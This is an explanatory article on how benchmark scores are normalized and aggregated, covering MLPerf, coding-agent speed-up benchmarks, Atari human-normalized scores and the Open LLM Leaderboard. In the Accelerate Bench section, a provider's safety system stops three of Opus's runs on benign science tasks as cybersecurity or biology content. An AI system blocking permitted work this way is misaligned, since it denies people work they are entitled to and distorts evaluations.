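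NVIDIA said at the time that the scores were normalized to bring them to a similar size, because some tasks take much longer to train than others. The website also listed the original times. ServeTheHome reported that a server with two Intel Xeon processors had a speedup of 6.6 on a task that involved learning to play Go.

The reference program was unoptimized, so the Xeons' score of 6.6 doesn't mean they were 6.6 times as fast as a P100. If the reference program took 600 minutes on the P100 and a well-tuned program took 200 minutes on the same chip, the P100 itself would score 3.

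The P100 scores probably disappeared with v0.6 in July 2019. AIwire's *Nvidia, Google Tie in Second MLPerf Training ‘At-Scale’ Round* (2019) names time to train as the main metric, and Mattson and colleagues, writing after both rounds, describe the results as training times. They don't mention the P100 or explain the change, but they warn that the reference programs aren't optimized and shouldn't be used to compare performance. A score with such a program's time in its numerator fits poorly with that advice. Normalization also had little remaining use because, as with SPEC's scores, the reference cancels out when two systems are compared on the same task. Normalizing is useful mainly for showing or combining several tasks, and MLPerf had decided against combining them.

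### Two reasons against a summary score

Mattson and colleagues accept that buyers might like a single score, but MLPerf does not publish one. One reason they give is that a single score has to weight the tasks, and MLPerf's users are so varied that "no weighting scheme is universally representative".

NVIDIA's v6.0 results show how much an overall score would depend on its weights. With 512 GPUs of one type, adapting Llama 2 took 0.4 minutes and training the image generator FLUX.1 took 17.1 minutes. Halving the Llama time would cut the total by about 1% for a laboratory that does each job once, but by 35% for one that adapts Llama a hundred times for every FLUX.1 run. Each laboratory can calculate its own saving from the published times, whereas a score with fixed weights would suit at most one of them.

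The other reason is that many companies enter only some of the tasks. Some chips serve only certain applications, and some models can't be trained with the large minibatches that the biggest systems need. Suppose system A has speedups of 8, 4 and 2 on three tasks, and system B enters only the first two, with 7 and 3.5. A's geometric mean is 4 and B's is 4.9, so B scores higher although it is slower on both tasks it entered. Using only the shared tasks gives A 5.7 and B 4.9, but then A's score depends on which tasks its rival entered.

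### NVIDIA and Google in November 2026

Training v6.1, published on 16 November 2026, has seven tasks. Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that only NVIDIA's platform had results for all of them. Google (2026) published ten results, some on its own Ironwood TPUs and others on NVIDIA GPUs.

Both companies' chips ran the new reinforcement learning task, in which a language model improves through trial and error. NVIDIA (2026) gives the time for its Vera Rubin system, and Eastmoney's *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026) gives Google's:

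| | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | Google Ironwood |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,024 | 640 |
| Time to reach the target | 10.44 min | 18.02 min |
| Chips × minutes | 10,691 | 11,533 |

NVIDIA's system reached the target in 58% of the time Google's took, using 60% more chips. This makes it the faster system, but doesn't show that its chips are faster. Google's system used only 8% more chip-minutes, and an uncertainty of about 5% in each result could account for that.

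Chip-minutes are also a poor way to compare systems of different sizes, because adding chips rarely shortens the time in proportion. In v0.6, NVIDIA trained ResNet-50 in 53 minutes on one server with 16 GPUs and in 80 seconds on 1,536 GPUs. The larger system had 96 times as many GPUs but was only 40 times as fast, so it used 2.4 times as many GPU-minutes. In v6.1, however, increasing the number of Vera Rubin GPUs from 256 to 1,024 cut the training time for the language model DeepSeek-V3 from 16 minutes to about 4, which is nearly proportional. Google's 640 chips may have had an advantage over NVIDIA's 1,024 in chip-minutes, but these two results can't show how large it was.

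In the DeepSeek-V3 task, NVIDIA's fastest system did not use its fastest chip. With 1,024 GPUs each, Vera Rubin took 4.14 minutes and the older GB300 took 8.03, but NVIDIA set the record for the round with a system of 10,240 GB300s. System size also affects inference rankings. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), AMD led the DeepSeek-R1 test in September with 512 GPUs, while NVIDIA's GB300 and GB200 entries had 288.

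The round's results don't show how fast Google's TPUs are on tasks that Google didn't enter. The chips may be slow at those tasks, or Google may have had other priorities.

### The case for a single score

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduces a benchmark for training methods rather than hardware, argues instead for summarizing results, partly to show progress from year to year. It accepts that separate times are enough for someone with one particular workload but calls them "too detailed in most situations". The benchmark assigns an infinite time to a method that misses the target within the time allowed, so failures still count in the summary. The same rule would be harsher on hardware makers, who may skip a task without having failed at it.

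Mattson and colleagues still used an average to describe progress. They reported that the best results for 16-chip systems had improved by an average factor of 1.3 between v0.5 and v0.6, despite the higher targets.

Without an official summary, companies choose which results to emphasize. NVIDIA's headline for v6.1 is "up to 2x" the performance of the GB300. The company's seven per-GPU ratios are 2, 1.6, 1.6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.4 and 1.4, and their geometric mean is 1.56. After the inference round of April 2026, The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* noted that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel each presented the numbers that suited them best.

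A score that required every task might also encourage chip makers to participate more fully. The Next Platform complained in 2022 that MLPerf had never become as universal as SPEC's tests because many chip makers entered irregularly or not at all. But the requirement could drive away makers of specialized chips, who would have nothing to gain from entering. An average over a stated group of tasks, for systems of the same size, would avoid most of these problems, though someone would still have to choose the tasks.

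### Rules for derived figures

MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* let anyone publish a composite score if they explain the method and don't present the score as official. The same applies to performance per chip or per dollar, and the basis of the comparison must be clear in both the text and a footnote.

MLCommons allows MLPerf results to be compared only with other MLPerf results for the same task and scenario, from versions it lists as compatible. This rules out comparing an MLPerf time with a SPEC score or a company's private timing of ResNet-50. Comparisons must also state any difference in division, availability or number of chips. MLCommons can demand corrections and bar repeat offenders from future rounds.

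Companies that submit MLPerf results may use only power consumption measured under MLPerf's rules, not a chip's rated power. In an example from the guidelines, one system processes 1,000 images per second with a 250-watt chip, and another processes 900 with a 150-watt version. Dividing by rated power would give 4 and 6 images per second per watt, a 50% lead for the second system. But the complete systems draw 500 and 400 watts, which gives 2 and 2.25, a 12.5% lead.

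Even a well-documented ratio depends on the test conditions. Koparkar reports that Vera Rubin delivers more than ten times the throughput per watt of the GB300 "at the same response speed", based on provisional results from MLPerf Endpoints, a newer inference suite. The footnote gives 41,414 tokens per second at 100.89 kilowatts for Vera Rubin and 2,210 at 60 kilowatts for the GB300, which is a ratio of 11 in throughput per watt. Both systems delivered at least 50 tokens per second to each user. However, 90% of requests received their first token within 4.7 seconds on Vera Rubin and within 2.3 seconds on the GB300, so the "same response speed" applies only after the first token.

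## Coding agents that speed up programs

Companies that enter MLPerf tune both their chips and their software. Another group of benchmarks keeps the computer fixed and tests how much faster an AI model can make the software. The model works as a coding agent, using a surrounding program called the harness to read files, edit code and run tests. It starts from a working program and submits a patch, a set of changes to the source code. Testers then check that the patched program still gives correct results and measure how long it takes to run.

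The base quantity is running time, as in SPEC CPU, but the score describes the AI model rather than the computer. Sponsors still have to choose a reference and an aggregation rule. They also have to decide how to treat patches that break the program, which are common.

### Five benchmarks

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write fast kernels, small programs that run on GPUs. The other four benchmarks use ordinary processors. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) take their tasks from the history of open-source projects, where a human expert has already made the code faster. The newest, *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), adapts scientific programs from supercomputing competitions and supplies no expert solution.

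| Benchmark | Tasks | Compared with | Result for one task | Aggregation rule | Failed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | 250 | Code in PyTorch, a machine learning library | Pass if correct and more than p times as fast | Share of tasks passed | No pass |
| GSO | 102 | Expert's program | Pass if correct and at least 95% as fast | Share of tasks passed | No pass |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | Original program | Cautious estimate of the running time saved | Arithmetic mean | 0 |
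| SWE-fficiency | 498 | Expert's program | Agent's speedup / expert's speedup | Harmonic mean | Same as an unchanged program |
| Accelerate Bench | 32 | Original program | Share of running time saved | Arithmetic mean | 0 |

A score of 20% on GSO means the agent matched the expert on a fifth of the tasks. On Accelerate Bench, it means the agent saved a fifth of the running time on average. A score of 0.2 on SWE-fficiency means roughly a fifth of the expert's speed.

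The two benchmarks that average time savings aren't comparable with each other either. SWE-Perf uses a statistical procedure to guard against noise. It runs each test 20 times with the old code and 20 times with the new, and discards outliers. It then shortens all the old times by 1%, 2%, 3% and so on, checking at each step whether the new times are still significantly shorter. The largest cut that passes this check is the recorded saving. If the old code takes about 10 seconds and the new code about 8, the plain saving is 20%, but with noisy timings SWE-Perf might record only 15%.

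The human experts' patches average 10.85% on SWE-Perf, whereas the weakest agent on Accelerate Bench scores 25.5%. This doesn't make the agent better than the experts, because SWE-Perf times the projects' existing unit tests, which take 0.28 seconds on average and often barely exercise the code that the expert improved. When Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran the experts' patches on four types of cloud machine for *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, the median saving on SWE-Perf was 0.03%. Only 11 of SWE-Perf's 140 patches met the benchmark's own admission rule in every rerun, compared with 39 of 102 for GSO and 411 of 498 for SWE-fficiency.

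### The original program or an expert's

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds and an agent's patch cuts this to 25. The table shows how the same patch scores if the expert's version takes 5 seconds or 30:

| | Expert takes 5 s | Expert takes 30 s |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over the original | 100 / 25 = 4 | 100 / 25 = 4 |
| Running time saved | 75% | 75% |
| Speed relative to the expert's program | 5 / 25 = 0.2 | 30 / 25 = 1.2 |
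| Result under GSO's rule | Fail | Pass |

Ma and colleagues give a real case from the data library pandas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made an operation 2.3 times as fast, which cut its running time by 57%. The expert had made it 20.5 times as fast, so the ratio of the agent's speedup to the expert's was only 0.113.

Both speedups start from the original program's time, so it cancels out of this ratio and a carelessly written original can't inflate the score. If the original in the invented task took 200 seconds, the same patch would save 87.5% instead of 75%, but its speed relative to the expert's program would not change. Another reason Shetty and colleagues used an expert's program is that speedups over the original varied considerably between machines, while the share of tasks on which agents matched the expert did not.

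An expert's patch is not always hard to match. Chen and colleagues looked at ten public submissions for each of 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose reference patches had held up when rerun. On 384 of these tasks, at least one submission was as fast as the expert's patch or faster. Liu and colleagues wrote a solver for one of their own tasks that ran 21 to 22 times as fast as the original, but an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash had already reached about 26 times.

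KernelBench shows that the reference can also affect the order of the models. Ouyang and colleagues compared the generated kernels with PyTorch's ordinary mode, called Eager, and with its compiler. The table gives the share of the 50 largest tasks on which two models from that time beat each reference:

| | Faster than Eager | Faster than the compiler |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 8% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 4% |

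The percentages represent only zero to four tasks, so they are weak evidence of which model was better. They do show that a comparison of pass rates, unlike one of geometric means, can change with the reference, because a new reference moves some tasks across the threshold and not others.

Researchers still use KernelBench's measure, sometimes with a higher threshold. *KernelZero* (2026) reports the share of tasks on which a single attempt is correct and more than twice as fast as PyTorch. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) makes the reference harder to beat by letting PyTorch use TF32, a faster but less precise number format. Against this reference, the best model, GPT-5.5, had a geometric mean speedup of 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

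### What a broken program is worth

A failed patch lowers a pass rate, but a mean of speedups must either assign the failure a number or leave it out. Zero would be too severe, since a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. *KernelBench-Verified* leaves failures out of its geometric mean and reports correctness separately, so an agent can have a high mean speedup because it solved only a few easy tasks.

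Accelerate Bench counts a failed patch as a speedup of 1 in its geometric mean, as if the user had kept the original program. SWE-fficiency also treats a failed patch as no change, but this lowers the score much more because the agent's speedup is compared with an expert's. If the expert made the program 50 times as fast, an unchanged program has a ratio of 1/50, or 0.02. That task adds 50 to the harmonic mean's sum of reciprocals, compared with 1 for a task on which the agent matches the expert.

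The largest expert speedup in SWE-fficiency is about 249,000. To keep such tasks from dominating the score, Ma and colleagues raise any ratio of agent speedup to expert speedup that is below 0.001 to 0.001. Even so, one task can add 1,000 to the sum of reciprocals in the harmonic mean. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and had the minimum ratio on one would score 498 / (497 + 1,000) = 0.33.

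Chen and colleagues compared eight agents on 498 tasks and found that the ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum, depending on the agent. One task with a ratio of 0.00134 accounted for a third of Claude Opus 4.5's sum. Without that task, the model's score would have been about 0.34 instead of 0.225.

They then raised the minimum ratio to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2. These are the results for the eight agents, which use models that newer ones have since replaced, with ranks in brackets:

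| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency | SWE-fficiency, minimum ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% (1) | 0.155 (3) | 0.952 (1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% (2) | 0.148 (4) | 0.944 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% (3) | 0.225 (1) | 0.904 (3) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% (4) | 0.102 (7) | 0.888 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% (5) | 0.116 (5) | 0.767 (7) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% (6) | 0.106 (6) | 0.818 (6) |
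| GPT-5 | 6.9% (7) | 0.157 (2) | 0.867 (5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% (8) | 0.031 (8) | 0.613 (8) |

GPT-5 ranks seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. The two official rankings disagree on 9 of the 28 possible pairs of agents. With the higher minimum, the rankings disagree on only 3. The higher minimum also raises Claude Opus 4.6's apparent speed from 16% to 95% of the experts' speed. Chen and colleagues don't propose 0.5 as the correct minimum, and a user who worries most about severe failures may prefer the official rule.

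The aggregation rule doesn't explain all of the disagreement. When Chen and colleagues applied a GSO-style pass rate to the SWE-fficiency results, 6 of the 28 pairs still differed, because the two benchmarks contain different tasks and the agents submitted different patches.

GSO also uses a harmonic mean, but only to combine several tests of the same patch. Shetty and colleagues give the example of a patch that makes one test ten times slower and another 1,000 times faster. The geometric mean of these speedups, 0.1 and 1,000, is 10, while the harmonic mean is 0.2. They chose the harmonic mean because agents submit patches like this. Liu and colleagues point out that the harmonic mean can still exceed 1 when a test has become slower, as with speedups of 0.75 and 1,000, which give about 1.5. Ruling out slowdowns altogether would require checking each test separately.

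### Accelerate Bench: 16 agents and 32 programs

Liu and colleagues published results for 16 agents in November 2026. The tasks include simulating molecules, modelling the atmosphere, assembling genomes and generating text with a small language model. An agent has eight hours per task and can try out its program on a few public inputs. The testers then time the final version on private inputs, which are often larger. The result for a correct program is

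share of time saved = 1 − new time / original time

A program that is wrong or no faster gets zero. The main score is the arithmetic mean over the 32 tasks, but the paper also reports the geometric mean speedup and the number of tasks above several thresholds. The table shows seven of the agents:

| Model | Time saved | Geometric mean speedup | Tasks at least 1.25× faster | 2× | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
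| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.83 | 32 | 23 | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 3.94 | 27 | 22 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 2.42 | 25 | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% | 2.40 | 24 | 17 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 2.47 | 22 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 37.9% | 1.92 | 24 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.9% | 2.13 | 16 | 11 | 3 | 3 |

Each agent's time saved and geometric mean speedup are calculated from the same programs and timings, but the two rankings differ. Sonnet leads Opus by 8 percentage points on time saved but is behind on speedup. Kimi K3 is seventh of the 16 agents on time saved, behind GPT-6.1 Sol, but third on speedup, ahead of Sol. Grok 4.6 is also behind GPT-6.1 Terra on time saved but ahead on speedup, even though Terra's programs were correct on all 32 tasks.

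(The three GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex harness and the others in Anthropic's Claude Code, so the scores compare combinations of model and harness.)

### Why time saved and speedup disagree

The time saved can't exceed 100% of a program's running time, but speedup has no upper limit. Doubling a program's speed saves 50% of its running time, and doubling it again saves another 25 percentage points. Going from 50 times as fast to 100 times as fast adds only one point, from 98% to 99%. If the score is the geometric mean of the speedups, each of these doublings raises it by about 2.2%.

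An example with two tasks shows how this reverses the order of two agents. One agent makes both programs four times as fast. The other fails on the first task and makes the second program 25 times as fast.

| | Steady agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speedups | 4 and 4 | 1 (failed) and 25 |
| Mean time saved | 75% | (0% + 96%) / 2 = 48% |
| Geometric mean speedup | 4 | 5 |
| Harmonic mean speedup | 4 | 1.92 |

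Kimi and Sol follow this pattern. Sol made 16 programs at least twice as fast, compared with Kimi's 13, but Kimi made 7 programs at least five times as fast, compared with Sol's 5. Sonnet sped up every program by at least a quarter, while Opus fell short of that on five tasks but made up for it with larger speedups on others.

A few tasks can have a large influence on a geometric mean. In an earlier version of the benchmark with 12 agents, a sparse equation solver and the text generator had very large speedups. Liu and colleagues calculated that these two tasks contributed 22% of all the time saved, but 38% of the total when each doubling of speed counted equally.

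### Time saved as a harmonic mean

The main score always ranks agents in the same order as the harmonic mean of their speedups, as long as failed and slower programs count as a speedup of 1. If program i has speedup sᵢ, it needs 1/sᵢ of its original time, so it saves

rᵢ = 1 − 1/sᵢ

Let r be the mean saving over n tasks. The reciprocals of the speedups are 1 − r₁ to 1 − rₙ, and they add up to n(1 − r). Therefore

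harmonic mean speedup = n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ) = n / [n(1 − r)] = 1 / (1 − r)

Sonnet's 67.4% corresponds to a harmonic mean speedup of 1 / 0.326 = 3.07, and Opus's 59.4% to 2.46. Sonnet therefore ranks higher by harmonic mean but lower by geometric mean, which is another case of the two means disagreeing. The harmonic mean here describes a workload in which every original program takes equally long. If each of the 32 originals took one hour, the full set would take about 10.4 hours with Sonnet's programs and 13.0 with Opus's, so Sonnet's are the better choice for that workload.

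### Stopped runs and noise

Three of Opus's runs failed because its provider's safety system flagged them as cybersecurity or biology content and stopped them, although the tasks were about simplifying graphs, searching for pulsars and simulating plasma. Liu and colleagues count each of these runs as zero time saved and a speedup of 1. In normal use, Claude Code would have passed the flagged requests to an older Claude model, but the testers' setup sent every request to Opus.

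On the other 29 tasks, Opus saved 65.6%. If the three stopped runs were replaced with Sonnet's results, Opus would score 65.2% overall. This means Sonnet saved about 62% on those three tasks and 68% on the other 29, so most of its 8-point lead comes from the stopped runs. Excluding those runs would raise Opus's geometric mean from 3.94 to about 4.5. Counting them as failures makes sense for a user whose requests would also stop there, but not for judging how well Opus can optimize programs.

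Each agent also had only one scored run per task. When the testers scored the same programs again, the main score typically moved by about 1.5 points. Part of this came from programs whose numerical error was close to the allowed limit, which could pass with one set of inputs and fail with another. If a program that is ten times as fast fails for this reason, the agent loses 90% / 32, or 2.8 points. Complete new runs varied more. The testers ran two agents three times, and the standard deviations were 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview.

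The choice of tasks also adds uncertainty. Liu and colleagues drew many random samples from the 32 tasks to estimate this uncertainty, and the 95% interval for Sonnet's lead over Opus ran from 0.0 to 17.3 points. Below these two, no agent was clearly ahead of the one ranked just below it.

New runs could also easily reverse the leads in geometric mean. Opus's lead over Sonnet is about 3%, and it would disappear if Opus's program for a single task were 2.5 times slower. Kimi's lead over Sol would disappear if Kimi's program for one task were about 2 times slower. The results therefore don't establish that Opus or Kimi is generally better at producing large speedups.

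### A better-configured baseline

Speedups over an original program may partly reflect poor settings in that program. To check this, Liu and colleagues applied standard compiler, vectorization and thread settings to the original programs without changing the source code. When a faster configuration passed the public tests, they used it as the new baseline, which they did for nine of the 32 tasks.

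The agents' scores fell by 0.5 to 2.4 points. Sonnet dropped from 67.4% to 66.3%, Opus from 59.4% to 58.3%, Sol from 49.2% to 46.9% and Kimi from 42.5% to 42.0%. The ranking stayed mostly the same, but GLM-5.3 overtook DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had led it by 0.4 points.

Better settings had by far the biggest effect on GROMACS, a molecular simulation program. They alone made it 2.23 times as fast, while GPT-6 Astra's three runs had made it 2.18 to 2.21 times as fast. Astra therefore cut the original's running time by about 54% but saved no time compared with the configured version. Standard settings made little difference on most other tasks, so poor configuration explains only a small part of the agents' gains.

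A more demanding reference can change the order much more. For the earlier version of the benchmark, Liu and colleagues also divided each speedup by the best that any of the 12 agents achieved on that task. Kimi K3 failed on the equation solver, where the best speedup was 89.46, so its ratio there was 1/89.46. This one task contributed more than half of the sum of reciprocals in Kimi's harmonic mean, and Kimi fell from eleventh place to last. The agents' order by geometric mean stayed the same because the common reference cancels out, as it does with SPEC's reference machine.

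## Atari games and the Open LLM Leaderboard: scores rescaled between two levels

Running time has a true zero, so benchmarks that measure it need only one reference. Video games and multiple-choice exams are different. A player who presses buttons at random may still earn points, and a student who guesses gets some answers right. Benchmarks of both kinds therefore often use two reference levels. A result equal to the lower level becomes 0, and a result equal to the upper level becomes 1:

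normalized score = (result − lower level) / (upper level − lower level)

For Atari games, the lower level is the score from random play and the upper level is a human player's score. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of language models run by the company Hugging Face, the lower level is the accuracy of random guessing and the upper level is a perfect score.

### From Zaxxon to the human-normalized score

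*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced software that lets programs play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Researchers use it mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns which moves earn points. Scores are hard to average across games because 20 is excellent in Pong and terrible in many others.

The paper's comparison of five learning methods showed that normalizing doesn't solve every problem. When the researchers scaled the results using the scores of simple baseline players, a method called LSH had by far the highest average, entirely because of one game, Zaxxon. But in game-by-game tests, LSH was significantly better than a rival method on 15 games and significantly worse on 36.

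The human reference became standard after 2015, when Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DQN, an agent that learned many Atari games from the screen image. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula, with a professional games tester as the upper level:

human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

If random play earns 200 points, the human 1,200 and the agent 900, the score is 700 / 1,000 = 0.7, or 70%.

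### How the human score sets a game's weight

Suppose random play earns 0 in two games and the human earns 100 in each. Agent P scores 80 and 40, and agent Q scores 50 and 60. If the sponsor had tested a weaker human who earned only 50 in the second game, the order of the agents would change:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Mean with human scores 100 and 100 | Mean with human scores 100 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
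| Agent P | 80 | 40 | (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.60 | (0.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.80 |
| Agent Q | 50 | 60 | (0.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.55 | (0.5 + 1.2) / 2 = 0.85 |

To see why, write p and q for the two agents' points in a game, h for the human's and r for random play's. When we subtract Q's mean score from P's, the r in each numerator drops out:

difference = average over the games of (p − q) / (h − r)

Each game's point difference is therefore multiplied by 1 / (h − r), which acts as the game's weight. P leads by 30 points in the first game and Q by 20 in the second. P is ahead overall when both games have a weight of 1/100. Halving the human score in the second game doubles that game's weight and puts Q ahead. The two agents tie when the human score in the second game is about 67.

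SPEC's reference machine cancels out because SPEC takes the geometric mean of ratios. A geometric mean would cancel the human score here in the same way if all the results were above random play. P's geometric mean is about 3% higher than Q's with either human score. The random level still wouldn't cancel, because the formula subtracts it before dividing.

The geometric mean also fails when an agent plays a game no better than chance. Suppose random play earns 50 points in the second game and the human earns 100. P's 40 points become (40 − 50) / (100 − 50) = −0.2, and the geometric mean of 0.8 and −0.2 would be the square root of a negative number. If P scored exactly 50 points, its geometric mean would be zero.

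*Atari-5* (2022), which looks for a small set of games that can stand in for the full collection, found that normalized scores still differed by many orders of magnitude between games. Logarithms, which the geometric mean also uses, normally suit such a wide range. Some algorithms had scored slightly below random play, which made their normalized scores negative, so the researchers had to clip those scores before taking logarithms. A geometric mean of the clipped scores would depend on the floor chosen. If the score is 1 on one game and clipped on another, the mean is 0.1 with a floor of 0.01 and 0.01 with a floor of 0.0001.

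*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) warns that existing normalizations can be exploited through such weights. It proposes the performance percentile instead, which scores each result by its position among other algorithms' results on the same task.

### Beginners and record holders

Sources disagree about how good the human reference is. Google called the player a professional tester, while *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) calls the same level the human average. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) calls it a beginner's level.

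They collected world records for 58 games and put them on the usual scale:

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 100% | 100% |
| Rainbow, a leading agent of the time | 200% | 800% |
| World records | 4,400% | 99,300% |

With the world record as the 100% level instead, Rainbow's published results had a median of 4.2% and a mean of 24.1%, and it beat the record in only two games. These percentages came from the same game scores that had put Rainbow at "twice human level" when the reference was one games tester.

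The new reference also changes how much each game counts in the average. If random play scores 0, a game whose record is ten times the old human score counts one tenth as much as before, and one whose record is 1,000 times that score counts one thousandth as much.

Shorter playing time might explain part of the gap between agents and the records. Record holders played for hours, whereas testers usually stopped an agent after 30 minutes, and some after five. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, where a good agent never dies, it scores about six times as many points in 30 minutes as in five. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore also tested Rainbow without a time limit. Under their stricter training rules, its median score rose only from 2.61% of the record to 2.83%, so the limit explains little of the gap on a typical game. The mean rose more, from 17.1% to 24.5%.

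In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 exceeded the usual human score on all 57 games of the standard set, and much research has since turned to how fast agents learn. Researchers still use the human reference, however. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) normalizes its results in the same way for 26 games, with 1 as average human performance. It reports the interquartile mean instead of a simple mean, on the grounds that agents master Breakout, Boxing and Krull so easily that these games would inflate a simple mean.

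### Mean, median and interquartile mean

The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the results and averages the rest. The first agent in this example has one extreme result, the second fails completely on three games, and the third is equally good at everything:

| Scores | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on four games, 20 on a fifth | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
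| 0 on three games, 1 on five | 0.63 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 on eight games | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The mean of 4.4 suggests that the agent is more than four times as good as the human, although it is half as good on four games out of five. The median is not affected by the extreme game, but it is also not affected by the failures of the agent with three zeros, so that agent ranks above the steady one. The interquartile mean drops one result at each end, because a quarter of five results is not a whole number. It still includes one of the three zeros, and the steady agent ranks higher.

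Some researchers limit the influence of extreme games by capping each score. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports scores clipped to between 0 and 1 alongside the interquartile mean. The agent with one extreme game would have a capped mean of 0.6. Capping suits someone who wants human-level play in every game, but it hides progress beyond that level.

The choice affects real rankings. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) tested seven agents on 56 games with three training runs each. Five of them had these human-normalized scores:

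| | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-D² (the paper's own method) | 31.33 | 4.09 | 4.98 |
| IMPALA-Macro | 18.01 | 2.36 | 2.69 |
| IMPALA | 16.55 | 2.33 | 3.17 |
| DQN | 9.49 | 1.77 | 1.89 |
| PPO | 4.47 | 1.73 | 1.90 |

IMPALA-Macro leads IMPALA by 9% on the mean but trails by 15% on the interquartile mean, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. DQN's mean is more than twice PPO's, yet their interquartile means are practically the same. RL-D² leads on all three measures, so it did best in this test whichever average is used.

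All three averages depend on the human reference. A game in the middle half still has its points divided by h − r, and a different human score could move it out of the middle half.

### A hundred runs of five algorithms

The interquartile mean became popular because of *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). Most papers had trained each agent only three to ten times per game, and Agarwal and colleagues wanted to know how much such results would change if someone repeated the experiment.

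They used Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, to learn each of 26 games. They trained five well-known algorithms 100 times on every game, which gave 2,600 scores per algorithm. Then they repeatedly drew small samples from these scores, treating each sample as a separate paper with only a few runs.

The median, then the usual summary for this benchmark, varied widely between samples. Researchers would need 50 to 100 runs to estimate it precisely, far more than is feasible for most. It was also biased. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the median with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over one of its rivals. The interquartile mean had much narrower confidence intervals because it uses the values of the middle half of the results, while a median depends on the values of only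 one or two.

Differences in evaluation procedure could affect scores more than differences between algorithms. The published results for CURL used the best score reached during training, whereas most papers reported the score at the end. CURL therefore appeared to beat an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER in the same way as CURL, it scored far above CURL's published results, and their data were strong evidence that DER performed better.

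They also re-examined results from much longer training on 55 games, where the ranking of the algorithms depended on the summary measure. Two agents, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, had normalized scores above 50 on the game James Bond. A score of 50 on one game adds 50 / 55 = 0.91 to the mean, almost as much as the mean of 1 that an agent would get by playing every game at human level.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing confidence intervals and a performance profile, a curve that gives the share of runs above each score. The profiles of two agents often cross. For example, IQN had more runs than Rainbow above twice the human level but fewer above lower thresholds, so which agent ranks higher depends on the threshold the reader cares about. The November 2026 paper includes such a profile.

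### Chance as zero on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face launched its leaderboard in 2023 to test freely available language models under identical conditions. The second version, which started in June 2024, replaced all the tests because the old ones left models little room to improve and some models had probably seen the questions in training. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* lists the six new tests. They include GPQA, which has PhD-level science questions with four options, and MMLU-Pro, which has general knowledge questions that mostly have ten. In the mathematics test MATH and the instruction-following test IFEval, models write their own answers.

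The new version also subtracted the effect of guessing. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives the rule:

normalized score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance is 1 divided by the number of options, or zero if the model writes its own answer. Any accuracy below chance counts as zero. An accuracy of 60% gives these scores:

| | Chance | Normalized score | Value of one more percentage point |
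|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 0% | 60.0 | 1.00 |
| Ten choices | 10% | 55.6 | 1.11 |
| Four choices | 25% | 46.7 | 1.33 |
| Two choices | 50% | 20.0 | 2.00 |

This formula is meant to recover the share of questions a model knows, and it does so if the model guesses blindly on the rest. If that share is k, the model's expected accuracy is k + (1 − k) × chance. Subtracting chance leaves k × (1 − chance), and dividing by 1 − chance leaves k. A model that knows half the answers should get 62.5% on a four-choice test and 55% on a ten-choice test, and both scores become 50 after normalization. Real models can often rule out some options without knowing the answer, so the normalized score is only a rough estimate of what they know.

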